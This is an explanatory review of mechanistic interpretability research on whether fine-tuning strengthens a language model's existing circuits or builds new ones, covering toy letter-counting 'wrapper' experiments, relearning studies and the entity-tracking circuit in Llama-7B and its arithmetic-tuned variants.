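# Does fine-tuning reweight existing circuits or build new ones? The mechanistic evidence

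## What fine-tuning changes, and why it matters whether a capability was already there

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model, called the base model, to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do better at a subject such as mathematics. The fine-tuned model often succeeds at tasks the base model failed. Fine-tuning may have strengthened mechanisms the base model already had, or it may have built new ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find out which by comparing the internal computations of the two models.

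*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, on short texts that place seven objects in seven lettered boxes. Each text breaks off after words like "Box F contains the", and the model has to supply the right object. Guessing among the seven would give an accuracy of 0.14, and Llama-7B reached 0.66. Surprisingly, two versions further trained only on arithmetic expressions, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both reached 0.82. A third version, trained on conversations between users and a chatbot, reached only 0.67.

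Sums contain no boxes, so it is not obvious what the arithmetic did. It could have built a new procedure for matching objects to boxes, or made an old one more accurate, or added parts to an old one. The scores fit all three. (The answer turned out to be mostly old machinery, with some additions.)

### The parts of a transformer

Llama-7B is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer L is

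h_L = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer L),

where h_0 is the vector that stands for the token at the start.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head working at the last word of "Box F contains the" computes a weight for every token so far, then copies information from the tokens with high weights into the stream at its own position. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, transforming the information there and often supplying stored facts.

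All of these components share one stream, so a later component can in principle use anything an earlier one wrote. Fine-tuning can therefore connect two components just by changing the weights with which the later one reads the stream.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses "fine-tuning" only for training on a much smaller dataset than the pretraining one, with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. Methods that fit this definition differ mainly in where the training signal comes from.

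Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example answers. These answers may be written by people or by another model, usually a stronger one, in which case the method is called distillation. The loss function is the same either way, so Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the label "SFT" gives little information about whether a model gained a new capability. That depends on what the examples contain and whether the base model could have produced them.

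Reinforcement learning (RL) works on the model's own answers. The model produces several, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many versions also penalise drift away from the base model. With that penalty, the ideal end point has a simple form, which Li and Liu use to separate reweighting from creation:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the right answer earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The right answer's factor is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model gave that answer once in a thousand attempts, its probability rises to about 96%. If the base probability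 was one in a trillion, it stays below one in ten million. Reweighting alone can therefore produce a huge gain on a benchmark. Real training only approximates the formula, though, and a pipeline that uses search or tools can find answers that the base model would almost never sample.

LoRA determines which weights are trained, and it works with any of these training signals. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction, so that the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it has only about 65,000. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA and FLoat-7B with ordinary training on the same data, and they did equally well on the boxes task.

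### Tools for looking inside

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Its nodes are attention heads or MLP layers, and each edge connects one node's output to a later node's input.

Researchers find circuits by patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing an internal activation with the one from another run. Suppose the answer to one prompt is "apple", and a second prompt has different boxes and objects. If replacing one head's output with its output from the second prompt cuts the probability of "apple" from 0.80 to 0.20, that head was carrying information the model needed to produce the answer. Path patching does the same to a single edge. Patching a component's activation from a fine-tuned model into the base model, on the same prompt, tests whether the improvement comes from that component.

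Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, Prakash and colleagues ablate every attention head outside it and divide the remaining accuracy by the full model's accuracy. A circuit with an accuracy of 0.60 by itself, in a model with an accuracy of 0.80, has a faithfulness of 0.75. Perfect scores are unusual. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so components outside it usually contribute too.

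A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some variable, such as the label of the queried box, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe may also be doing the computation itself. One check for this is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to induce a behaviour. They usually compute it by taking the average activation on prompts that produce the behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. If adding the vector makes a base model act like its fine-tuned version, that is some evidence that the base model already had the mechanisms it needed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the vector can work through pathways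 that the model doesn't normally use for the task.

### Revealing and conferring

Fine-tuning reveals a capability if the base model already had it, and confers it if the base model didn't. Other writers call the first elicitation and the second creation or teaching.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why this matters for safety. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and compute, whereas a capability that has to be taught puts up a higher and more predictable barrier. A developer who watches a base model fail at a dangerous task, and then publishes its weights, is betting on the second case. Ordinary measurements won't settle the bet. A latent capability and an absent one can start from the same score, and in both cases accuracy and loss can improve as the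 training data grows. (Donoway and colleagues propose to measure the information that training writes into the weights.)

The dispute is liveliest over RL, and *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) sets out the conflicting evidence. Base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get a large number of attempts at each problem, which suggests reweighting. But in controlled experiments, models that had learned two functions f and g separately learned the combination f(g(x)) through RL, without having seen it before. Qu concludes that the question has no general answer, because it depends on whether the base model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a whole solution. In tests on three small models, some could reliably perform every step but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest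 amount of supervised practice at combining the steps fixed this.

A more basic problem is that if success after training always showed that the capability was latent, a network with random weights would already have every capability it could ever be trained to have, including chess and Portuguese. No training would ever confer a capability. Treating fine-tuning as a different kind of process from training doesn't solve this problem. Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that fine-tuning a model is just training that starts from the old weights, so the two differ only in degree.

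Treating anything the base model can output as a capability has the same problem. A language model gives nonzero probability to practically any string of tokens, so "the base model could already produce this answer" is true of nearly every answer. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random. It would eventually print a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. Li and Liu respond by considering only what a model can produce within a finite budget.

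The usual solution is to set a cutoff and count fine-tuning as revealing a capability only if it used less than some amount of data, compute or information. Harding and Sharadin argue in a footnote that if a tiny amount of compute, relative to the original training, is enough to make a model succeed, that is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. On their account, having the ability means roughly that the model would reliably succeed if it tried. This reasoning is sensible, but the amount of training is only an indirect measure of what was in the model beforehand, and nothing special happens inside a network when training passes the cutoff.

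On the mechanistic view, fine-tuning reveals a capability when the improved behaviour runs on a mechanism that the base model already had. This excludes the random network, which may be perfectly trainable at chess but contains no mechanism for playing it before training. The view also allows for capabilities that never show in a model's outputs. Jain and colleagues say a model has a capability, over some range of inputs, if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, even when later layers do something else with it. When fine-tuning adds a small, localized transformation of this sort on top of an old capability, they call it a "wrapper".

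### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

We can tell whether fine-tuning reused a mechanism or built a new one only if we define what counts as the same mechanism. "Same mechanism" can mean that the same components produce the behavior, that the same connections link them, or that they compute the same function.

"The same function" has to mean the same procedure, with the same intermediate quantities in the same roles, perhaps carried out more reliably. It can't mean an identical mapping from input to output, because a model that scores 0.82 where its base scored 0.66 must give different outputs on some prompts. Prakash and colleagues treat whether the function is the same as a separate question from whether the same heads are involved, and test it with different experiments.

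An invented network shows how the senses can differ. It takes a number x and has three components, one per layer. A adds one to its input, B doubles its input, and C outputs the sum of its inputs. In the base model, A and B both take x as input, and C takes the outputs of A and B. After fine-tuning, B takes A's output instead of x, and C takes only B's output.

| | Base model | After fine-tuning | Same? |
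|---|---|---|---|
| Components | A, B, C | A, B, C | yes |
| Connections | x→A, x→B, A→C, B→C | x→A, A→B, B→C | no |
| Function | (x + 1) + 2x = 3x + 1 | 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2 | no |

For x = 3, the output changes from 10 to 8. Each of the three components does the same job before and after fine-tuning, and ablating any one of them ruins the answer in both cases. A researcher who compared only lists of important components would therefore find no difference. Detecting the change requires comparing the edges between components or what the whole circuit computes. This example is a simple version of the f(g(x)) experiments, in which fine-tuning creates a new route between existing skills.

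No combination of the base network's components computed 2x + 2, so judged by its connections, the network lacked that capability. But a linear probe placed after the first layer would recover 2x + 2 perfectly, since it only has to double the x + 1 that A has written there. The network therefore already had the capability under the definition of Jain and colleagues, which they present as an idealization.

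If fine-tuning had made B triple its input without changing the wiring, the components and connections would match but the function would differ. Barez and colleagues report the reverse in real models during pretraining, where an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change. Comparing only the attention heads would then suggest a new mechanism even though the algorithm is the same.

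## Experiments on small models whose mechanisms are known

Researchers comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version usually have to infer both mechanisms, and a mistake about either can look like a change. Jain and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying small models that they had built to have the capability, in some cases by writing the mechanism by hand. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a wrapper on top of them. The evidence for this is good under some training conditions, but under others their models clearly learned something new.

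### What counts as a wrapper

Jain and colleagues split each input x into two parts: x_i identifies the task and x_d holds the data. In "count the a's in cabba", the string "cabba" is the data and the rest identifies the task. Let f be the function that gives the right answer to that task. On their linear-readout definition, the model has the capability f if every input with that identifier has some layer l where

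Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d).

M is the model, and Read_l is the readout at layer l.

Suppose fine-tuning turns f(x_d) into g(f(x_d)), so that the model works out the old answer and then modifies it. The old capability is strongly relevant to the new task if g(f(x_d)) gives the right answer on every input the new task can contain. It is weakly relevant if g(f(x_d)) is right on the fine-tuning examples but fails on others. In Jain and colleagues' example, the new task is to continue a film review in the same tone. Recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting words like "not" is only weakly relevant, because these words are common in negative reviews but also appear in praise. When the old capability was weakly relevant, the researchers could often find specific neurons or layers in the later half of the model that seemed to carry out g, the wrapper.

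### Counting the a's and adding one

The hand-written models came from Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The main program counts the a's in a string. Its compiled model has three blocks with one attention head each, and the program specifies how the model counts.

The other models learned their capabilities through ordinary training on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols at random until only letters remain. These models had about 3 million parameters and six layers. They learned five families of tasks, such as counting a letter over the last 40 positions or finding where it occurs for the sixth time. Jain and colleagues controlled whether the models could count b's before fine-tuning by choosing how often the counting questions were about b. The researchers knew which capabilities the training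 had taught, but they still had to infer the mechanisms behind them.

Fine-tuning then trained the model only to count b's. Some or all of the strings had exactly one more b than a's, so a model that can count a's can get the right answer without looking at the b's. In this shortcut, f is the number of a's, and g(n) = n + 1. A model using it correctly answers 4 for a string with three a's and four b's, but it also answers 4 instead of 5 for a string with three a's and five b's.

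The table shows a grammar model's accuracy on strings without the shortcut after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at three learning rates. Only one in a thousand of the counting questions in its pretraining were about b's, and it counted b's correctly 27.1% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Rate 10⁻⁴ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 51.8% |
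| Half | 99.9% | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 8.9% |
| All | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

When every training string had the shortcut, the models failed almost completely on these ordinary strings but scored at least 99.9% on strings where the shortcut held. A model that counts the a's and adds one would produce this pattern. When no training string had the shortcut, fine-tuning at the two higher learning rates raised the model's score from 27.1% to nearly perfect. Jain and colleagues accept that in cases like this the model learned to count the new letter during fine-tuning. It may have reused parts of its a-counter, but the a-counter's output alone could not have given the answers.

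At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with the shortcut in half the strings, the model scored 81.4% on shortcut strings and 18.4% on ordinary ones after 1,000 steps. By 10,000 steps it scored above 98% on both. The model learned the shortcut before real counting, so whether a researcher finds a wrapper can depend on when training stopped. This also makes the effect of the learning rate harder to interpret. Ten thousand steps at a hundredth of the rate move the weights much less, so the results in the right-hand column may partly reflect unfinished training.

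A model trained on more b-counting questions before fine-tuning was less prone to adopt the shortcut. When b's had come up in one in ten counting questions, the model counted them with 99.9% accuracy before fine-tuning. It still scored 99.4% on ordinary strings after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with the shortcut in 80% of the data. When the shortcut was in all of the data, the score fell to 3.6%, since nothing in the training data penalised using it.

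### Looking for the old counter

Judged by its outputs, the model with little practice on b's also lost its old skill. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with the shortcut in every training example, its accuracy at counting a's on ordinary strings fell from 100% to 17.5%. Jain and colleagues used several tools to check whether the a-counter was gone.

The compiled models allow the most direct check, because the researchers knew which tokens the counting head should attend to. Before fine-tuning, it attended to the a's. After fine-tuning on shortcut data, it still attended to the a's and hardly at all to the b's, even at a learning rate high enough to teach real counting (10⁻² for these models). Fine-tuning at the same rate on data without the shortcut made the head attend to the b's as well.

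For the grammar models, the researchers turned to pruning, which means permanently setting selected neurons to zero. They picked the neurons whose removal should most reduce the loss on the old task, as estimated from the product of each weight and its gradient. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate with a weakly relevant capability, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a's. Accuracy on the new task fell at the same time. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%, though only if fine-tuning had used shortcut data. The method does get some help from the right answers when it chooses what to remove. Still, it's hard to see how deleting a dozen neurons could create a counter that wasn't there. (The number of neurons removed also gives a rough size for the wrapper, which could be useful in a test for revealing.)

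Linear probes recovered the number of a's from the fine-tuned grammar models, at much the same layers as before fine-tuning. Under the definition above, models that gave wrong answers about a's therefore still had the capability to count them. Probe accuracy dropped noticeably only when the learning rate was higher and the capability was weakly relevant.

The last tool is reverse fine-tuning, which means training the fine-tuned model on its old task again, at a lower learning rate than before. If the skill comes back much faster than a control model can learn it, fine-tuning must have left some of it in place. The control here, which had learned to count b's but never a's, took about 4,500 steps to count a's perfectly, and did so only at the larger of two learning rates. Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. Wrappers appear when the capability is weakly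 relevant, and in that case recovery took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control. Reverse fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence for wrappers than pruning is.

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the skill deliberately by training models to answer with the number of b's when asked about a's. The skill still returned faster than in the controls. In another experiment, meant to imitate a jailbreak, they pretrained models with three markers for the same counting task, then fine-tuned them on b's with only one of those markers. The fine-tuned models failed to count a's when the prompt contained that marker, but counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided b's had been common enough in pretraining.

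These experiments test whether the old skill survives fine-tuning and whether the new behaviour uses it. Probes, reverse fine-tuning and the alternative markers are evidence only of survival, since a model could build a separate b-counter and leave the a-counter idle. The compiled model that attended to both letters may have done something close to this. The evidence that the new behaviour used the old counter comes from the attention maps, the characteristic errors on ordinary strings, and pruning, where deleting the same few neurons damaged the new skill and restored the old one. A mechanistic criterion for revealing needs this kind of evidence, because survival is also compatible with conferring.

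### Stories without twists

Counting letters is very unlike ordinary language, so Jain and colleagues repeated some of the tests on 91-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories. This is a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with labels for features such as dialogue or a twist. They fine-tuned the models to keep them from writing twists.

The researchers tried three fine-tuning methods. In filtering, they continued training the model on stories without twists. Randomisation used the same stories but added a request for a twist to some of the prompts, so that the model learned to ignore it. Relabelling, which they call "mix and match", also used only stories without twists, but replaced the label for foreshadowing with the label for a twist. They then fine-tuned the models on stories with twists, a step called reverse fine-tuning. The control had seen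 no twists in pretraining, so it learned them for the first time in this step. The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, according to a classifier with 92% accuracy.

| Method | Learning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Relabelling | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
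| Filtering | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Relabelling | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Every fine-tuned model was ahead of the control after 30 steps, but most had started ahead of it because filtering and relabelling had not really removed the twists. Only the randomisation models allow a fair comparison, since they began at 12%, like the control. After 30 steps they reached 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. That lead is real but modest given such noisy data, and it had gone by 3,000 steps. The control remained worse at predicting the text of stories with twists. Probes could also still detect from the fine-tuned models' activations whether a story contained a twist, with little loss of accuracy at the lower learning rate and somewhat more at the higher one.

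### How the learning rate matters

The wrapper result depends heavily on the size of the weight updates. In the grammar models, pruning uncovered wrappers at the smallest learning rate regardless of what share of the strings had the shortcut, but at the largest rate it uncovered them only when every string had it. In the compiled models, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻¹ destroyed the a-counter, and reverse fine-tuning could not restore it.

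A second compiled program sorts the letters of a string and reads off the one at a fixed rank. Fine-tuning trained the model to output the letter at a different rank, which it could do most easily by keeping the sorting and changing the position it reads. The model did this at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, and reached 91.1% accuracy on strings without a planted shortcut. Learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻² damaged the sorting, and accuracy was only 28.5% and 52.6%, respectively. At 10⁻¹, accuracy rose to 99.3%, although the original sorting step was no longer intact. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model kept the old mechanism or destroyed it and learned another.

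*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses a toy regression model in which pretraining and fine-tuning need overlapping features. Small learning rates kept the model close to its pretrained features while it fitted the new task, but large ones made it forget the features that the new task didn't need. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) studied language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They found that a base model often took on a fine-tuned model's trained habit, such as answering in German, when given that model's stored representations of the prompt. Most trained task skills did not transfer this way, and habits trained at higher learning rates depended less on those representations.

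A fine-tuned network can keep its old features and still learn new ones, so finding the old features intact doesn't show that fine-tuning built nothing. In experiments with two-layer networks, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with methods that limit damage to pretrained features. With two of these methods, the network learned a new feature and its old ones stayed almost unchanged, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights distorted the old features.

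### Later tests of the wrapper result

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, cites this result and the work on the boxes task as evidence that current fine-tuning methods mainly make "shallow edits", and adds that safety training may therefore be easy to undo. The small models give only limited support for such broad claims. They let researchers check an interpretation against a known program, but the tasks, such as counting letters, were narrow, and the planted shortcut guaranteed that a simple wrapper would fit the training data. Real fine-tuning data may offer no such shortcut.

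In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in effect ran a reverse fine-tuning test with better controls. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two models' outputs matched almost perfectly. This removed the head start that spoiled much of the TinyStories comparison. When both models were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The results were similar when the skill removed was multiplication and division.

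This is strong evidence that a skill can remain in the weights after it has disappeared completely from the outputs. It doesn't specifically support a wrapper, because Lee and colleagues didn't look for the components responsible. Relearning could be fast because the mechanism is intact behind a small block, or because fragments of it remain and are easy to reconnect.

Testing facts instead of skills can rule out relearning almost entirely. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model on questions about half of the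 original people and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so any correct answers had to come from facts still stored in the weights. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% if retraining began within those first 150 steps, and to 96% if it began at the end of the new training.

Jain and colleagues had usually found wrappers in the later layers, but Zheng and colleagues traced the disruption mainly to the bottom layers, including the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. Freezing the bottom layers while the model learned the new material raised its accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. So fine-tuning can leave old knowledge in place and still change how the model processes a question from the start, which is not much like adding a wrapper on top.

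Even an intact mechanism may not extend to new facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines transformers that had learned to chain two facts, as in finding the birthplace of a book's author, through grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and starts to generalise only after much longer training. Fine-tuning then added new facts. If the new fact belonged in the first step (who wrote the book), the models could often complete the chain immediately. If it belonged in the second step (where the author was born), they found the author but couldn't finish without either far more fine-tuning data or another period of grokking. The old circuit was only partly reusable, so this case doesn't fit neatly into a test that must classify an ability as either "revealed" or "conferred".

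The arrangement of circuits before fine-tuning also matters. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, inferring which from four examples. Some models were trained on equal numbers of both tasks throughout. For others, the training mix started at 90% copy-last examples and gradually became even. In the models with the uneven start, the two tasks used largely separate parts of the second layer. Ablating that layer's attention cut copy-first accuracy to about 2% but left copy-last accuracy at 99%. In the evenly trained models, both tasks depended on that attention.

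Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep performing the other. Patching activations in the components that had originally performed the tasks could trigger a refusal, so they concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed those components and hadn't merely changed the final readout. Patching can't completely rule out a late wrapper, because later components would also respond to the patched activations. Evenly trained models began refusing the permitted task as well, especially early in fine-tuning, while the models with separate circuits rarely did. Both groups were fine-tuned in the same way, and the difference came from the circuits they had formed in pretraining. The comparison includes only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models, because the rest hadn't learned both tasks well enough, but all 100 of the models with separate circuits.

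## The entity-tracking circuit before and after fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues could check their account of a model against a program they had written, but nobody can do that with a full-sized language model, so researchers have to find the circuit first. Prakash and colleagues found the circuit Llama-7B uses for the boxes task, then tested whether it also explained the higher scores of versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism. Their evidence mostly supports that, but the heads they found in Llama-7B account for less than half of the improvement.

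### Finding the circuit

Nothing moves between boxes in these prompts. The descriptions name the object first ("the apple is in Box G"), but the question names the box first ("Box G contains the"), so a model can't answer by finding the longest matching run of words and copying what comes next.

To find the heads involved, Prakash and colleagues applied path patching to 300 prompts. For each one they wrote a noise prompt with different letters, objects and question. They then ran Llama-7B on the original prompt while replacing the signal along one path with its value from the noise prompt, and scored the path as

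(p_patch − p_org) / p_org.

Here p_org is the normal probability of the right object, and p_patch is its probability after the replacement. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the score is −0.25. The search works backwards, starting with the heads that most directly affect the output, then moving to the heads that most affect those, and continuing until it has four groups.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't say how many to keep. The researchers kept 90 and then pruned them. To judge a head v, they first removed a set K of other heads from its group, since these might cover for it, and then measured how much more accuracy the circuit C lost without v:

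[F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)] / F(C without K and v),

where F is accuracy. Dropping the heads that scored below 1% left 72. This total counts a head again if it works at a second word, so the circuit has 67 different heads, out of the 1,024 in Llama-7B. It has no MLP layers of its own, because the researchers left all of those switched on throughout.

### One prompt through the four groups

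Suppose the list opens with a book in Box D, continues with "the apple is in Box G", and the prompt ends "Box G contains the". The circuit handles it in four steps:

1. At the first "G", five structure-reader heads attend to the words around it ("the apple is in Box") and collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the second "G", in the question, 20 position-detector heads attend back to the first "G" and pick up where the matching box comes in the list.
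3. At the final "the", seven position-transmitter heads attend to the second "G" and copy this position into the stream of the last word.
4. Also at the final "the", 40 value-fetcher heads use the position to decide where to attend. They attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

Llama-7B determines that the queried box comes second, then retrieves the second object. It gets "apple" from the word itself rather than from a copy stored at the letter G. The researchers tested this by stopping the last word from attending to chosen earlier words. Performance fell when they blocked the second "G" in the model's earlier layers or "apple" in its later ones, but not when they blocked a random word.

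### How much of the gain the old circuit delivers

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, with all other heads ablated. Vicuna-7B is the version trained on conversations.

| Model | Further training | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Random heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
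| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Prakash and colleagues reported as the main result of their talk that the base circuit restores at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' performance. That figure includes what Llama-7B could already do before fine-tuning. If arithmetic training had not improved the 72 heads at all, they would still score 0.66 in Goat, and their faithfulness would be 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. The reported 0.89 is only moderately higher.

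Goat and FLoat each gained 0.16 in accuracy over Llama. The 72 old heads improved by 0.07 in Goat and 0.06 in FLoat, which works out from the table to about 44% and 38% of the gain. Each accuracy comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 0.02, so these shares are rough and the difference between them is not meaningful. They may also overstate the heads' contribution, because the test leaves the fine-tuned model's MLP layers running and counts any improvement there as part of the circuit's.

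The Vicuna result doesn't answer this question, because there was hardly any gain to explain. Vicuna's high faithfulness only shows that conversational training left the circuit working. The random baseline isn't much help either, because switching off most of the heads breaks the model. Random sets of heads scored far below the 0.14 expected from guessing.

### The larger circuits in the fine-tuned models

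The rest of the gain must involve heads outside the original 72. Prakash and colleagues repeated their search in Goat and FLoat and found 175 heads in each, arranged in the same four groups at the same words. They describe these circuits as roughly a superset of Llama's. In each model, 54 of Llama's 72 heads reappear in the same group. Five of Llama's value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters, but only one of the five appears there in FLoat, which was trained on the same data. Noise in the rankings may explain these shifts better than a change in the heads' function.

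The researchers infer that fine-tuning added components because the circuit grew from 72 heads to 175. But they started pruning from 200 heads in the arithmetic models and only 90 in Llama. Llama's circuit might have been larger if they had started from 200 there too.

An appendix contains a better test of whether the extra heads were new. The researchers ran the circuits from Goat and FLoat inside the other models, including the unchanged Llama-7B.

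| Model | Full model | Goat's 175 heads | FLoat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Llama-7B scores 0.77 with only Goat's heads left on, compared with 0.66 with all of its heads. The researchers suspect that some of Llama's heads work against the right answer, and that the ablation happened to silence them. Whatever the reason, the improvement closes about 69% of the gap to Goat without any change to Llama's weights. This is strong evidence that much of what Goat does was already possible with those weights. Many of the heads that look like additions must have been useful before fine-tuning.

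FLoat's heads raise Llama's accuracy only to 0.69, though, so both the result and any estimate of how much training improved "the circuit" depend heavily on the choice of heads. With Goat's 175 heads as the circuit, accuracy rises by only 0.04 between Llama and Goat (from 0.77 to 0.81), but with FLoat's 175 heads it rises by 0.13 between Llama and FLoat (from 0.69 to 0.82). I see no good reason to prefer either estimate.

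None of the circuits is the whole mechanism. After the researchers removed all 68 value fetchers from the full FLoat model, it still answered 51% of prompts correctly, whereas FLoat's circuit without them scored 8%. Other heads must be able to fetch the object, perhaps as backups that become active only when the usual ones fail.

### Whether the heads kept their jobs

The same heads could play different roles after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues tested this with desiderata-based component masking, which uses pairs of prompts to identify what kind of information a head carries. The original prompt might put the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and ask about Box X. A second prompt puts the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C. They patch heads from the second prompt into the original one and see how the answer changes.

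| Information tested | Second prompt asks about | Answer if the heads carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B, which holds the cup | cup |
| Box letter | Box Y, which appears only in the original list | pot |
| Position | Box C, which is third in its list | cross |

Trying every combination of heads would take far too long, so the method learns a mask, with one number per head that settles whether to patch it. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

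−(the model's score for the target answer) + 0.01 × (the number of heads patched).

The mask therefore selects a small set of heads that together produce the target answer. In Llama, it selected all 40 value fetchers in the object test, and 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors in the position test. The structure readers had little effect on any of the three tests and are named only for where they attend.

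When the researchers patched the selected heads in the fine-tuned models, each group still carried the same kind of information. The value fetchers performed better than in Llama, by 20% in Goat. The position heads performed about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama, and better in FLoat. In the larger circuits of Goat and FLoat, the groups of heads had the same roles.

This is decent evidence that the function stayed the same at a coarse level. The test distinguishes only three kinds of information, so a head could carry position in a new way and still pass. It also provides little evidence about the connections between heads. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* directly examines how those connections change.

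"Position" is a rather loose description. In follow-up tests on Llama, the researchers altered the second prompt in eleven ways and checked whether the patched transmitters still pointed to the expected place. They did in only 16 to 38% of cases. The figure was about 35% with filler text at the start or end, 25% with an extra object and box at the start, and 20% when extra boxes were mentioned before the right one. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model counts pairs of objects and boxes rather than words, and say that more work is needed to determine exactly what the signal is.

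### Patching from one model into another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat or FLoat on the same prompt.

Patching the value fetchers brought Llama up to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and patching the position transmitters also gave a substantial gain. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had improved how these heads represent the object and its position. The experiment does establish that the models' internal formats are compatible. If arithmetic training had changed how Goat encodes an object or a position, Llama's later layers could not have used the patched signals.

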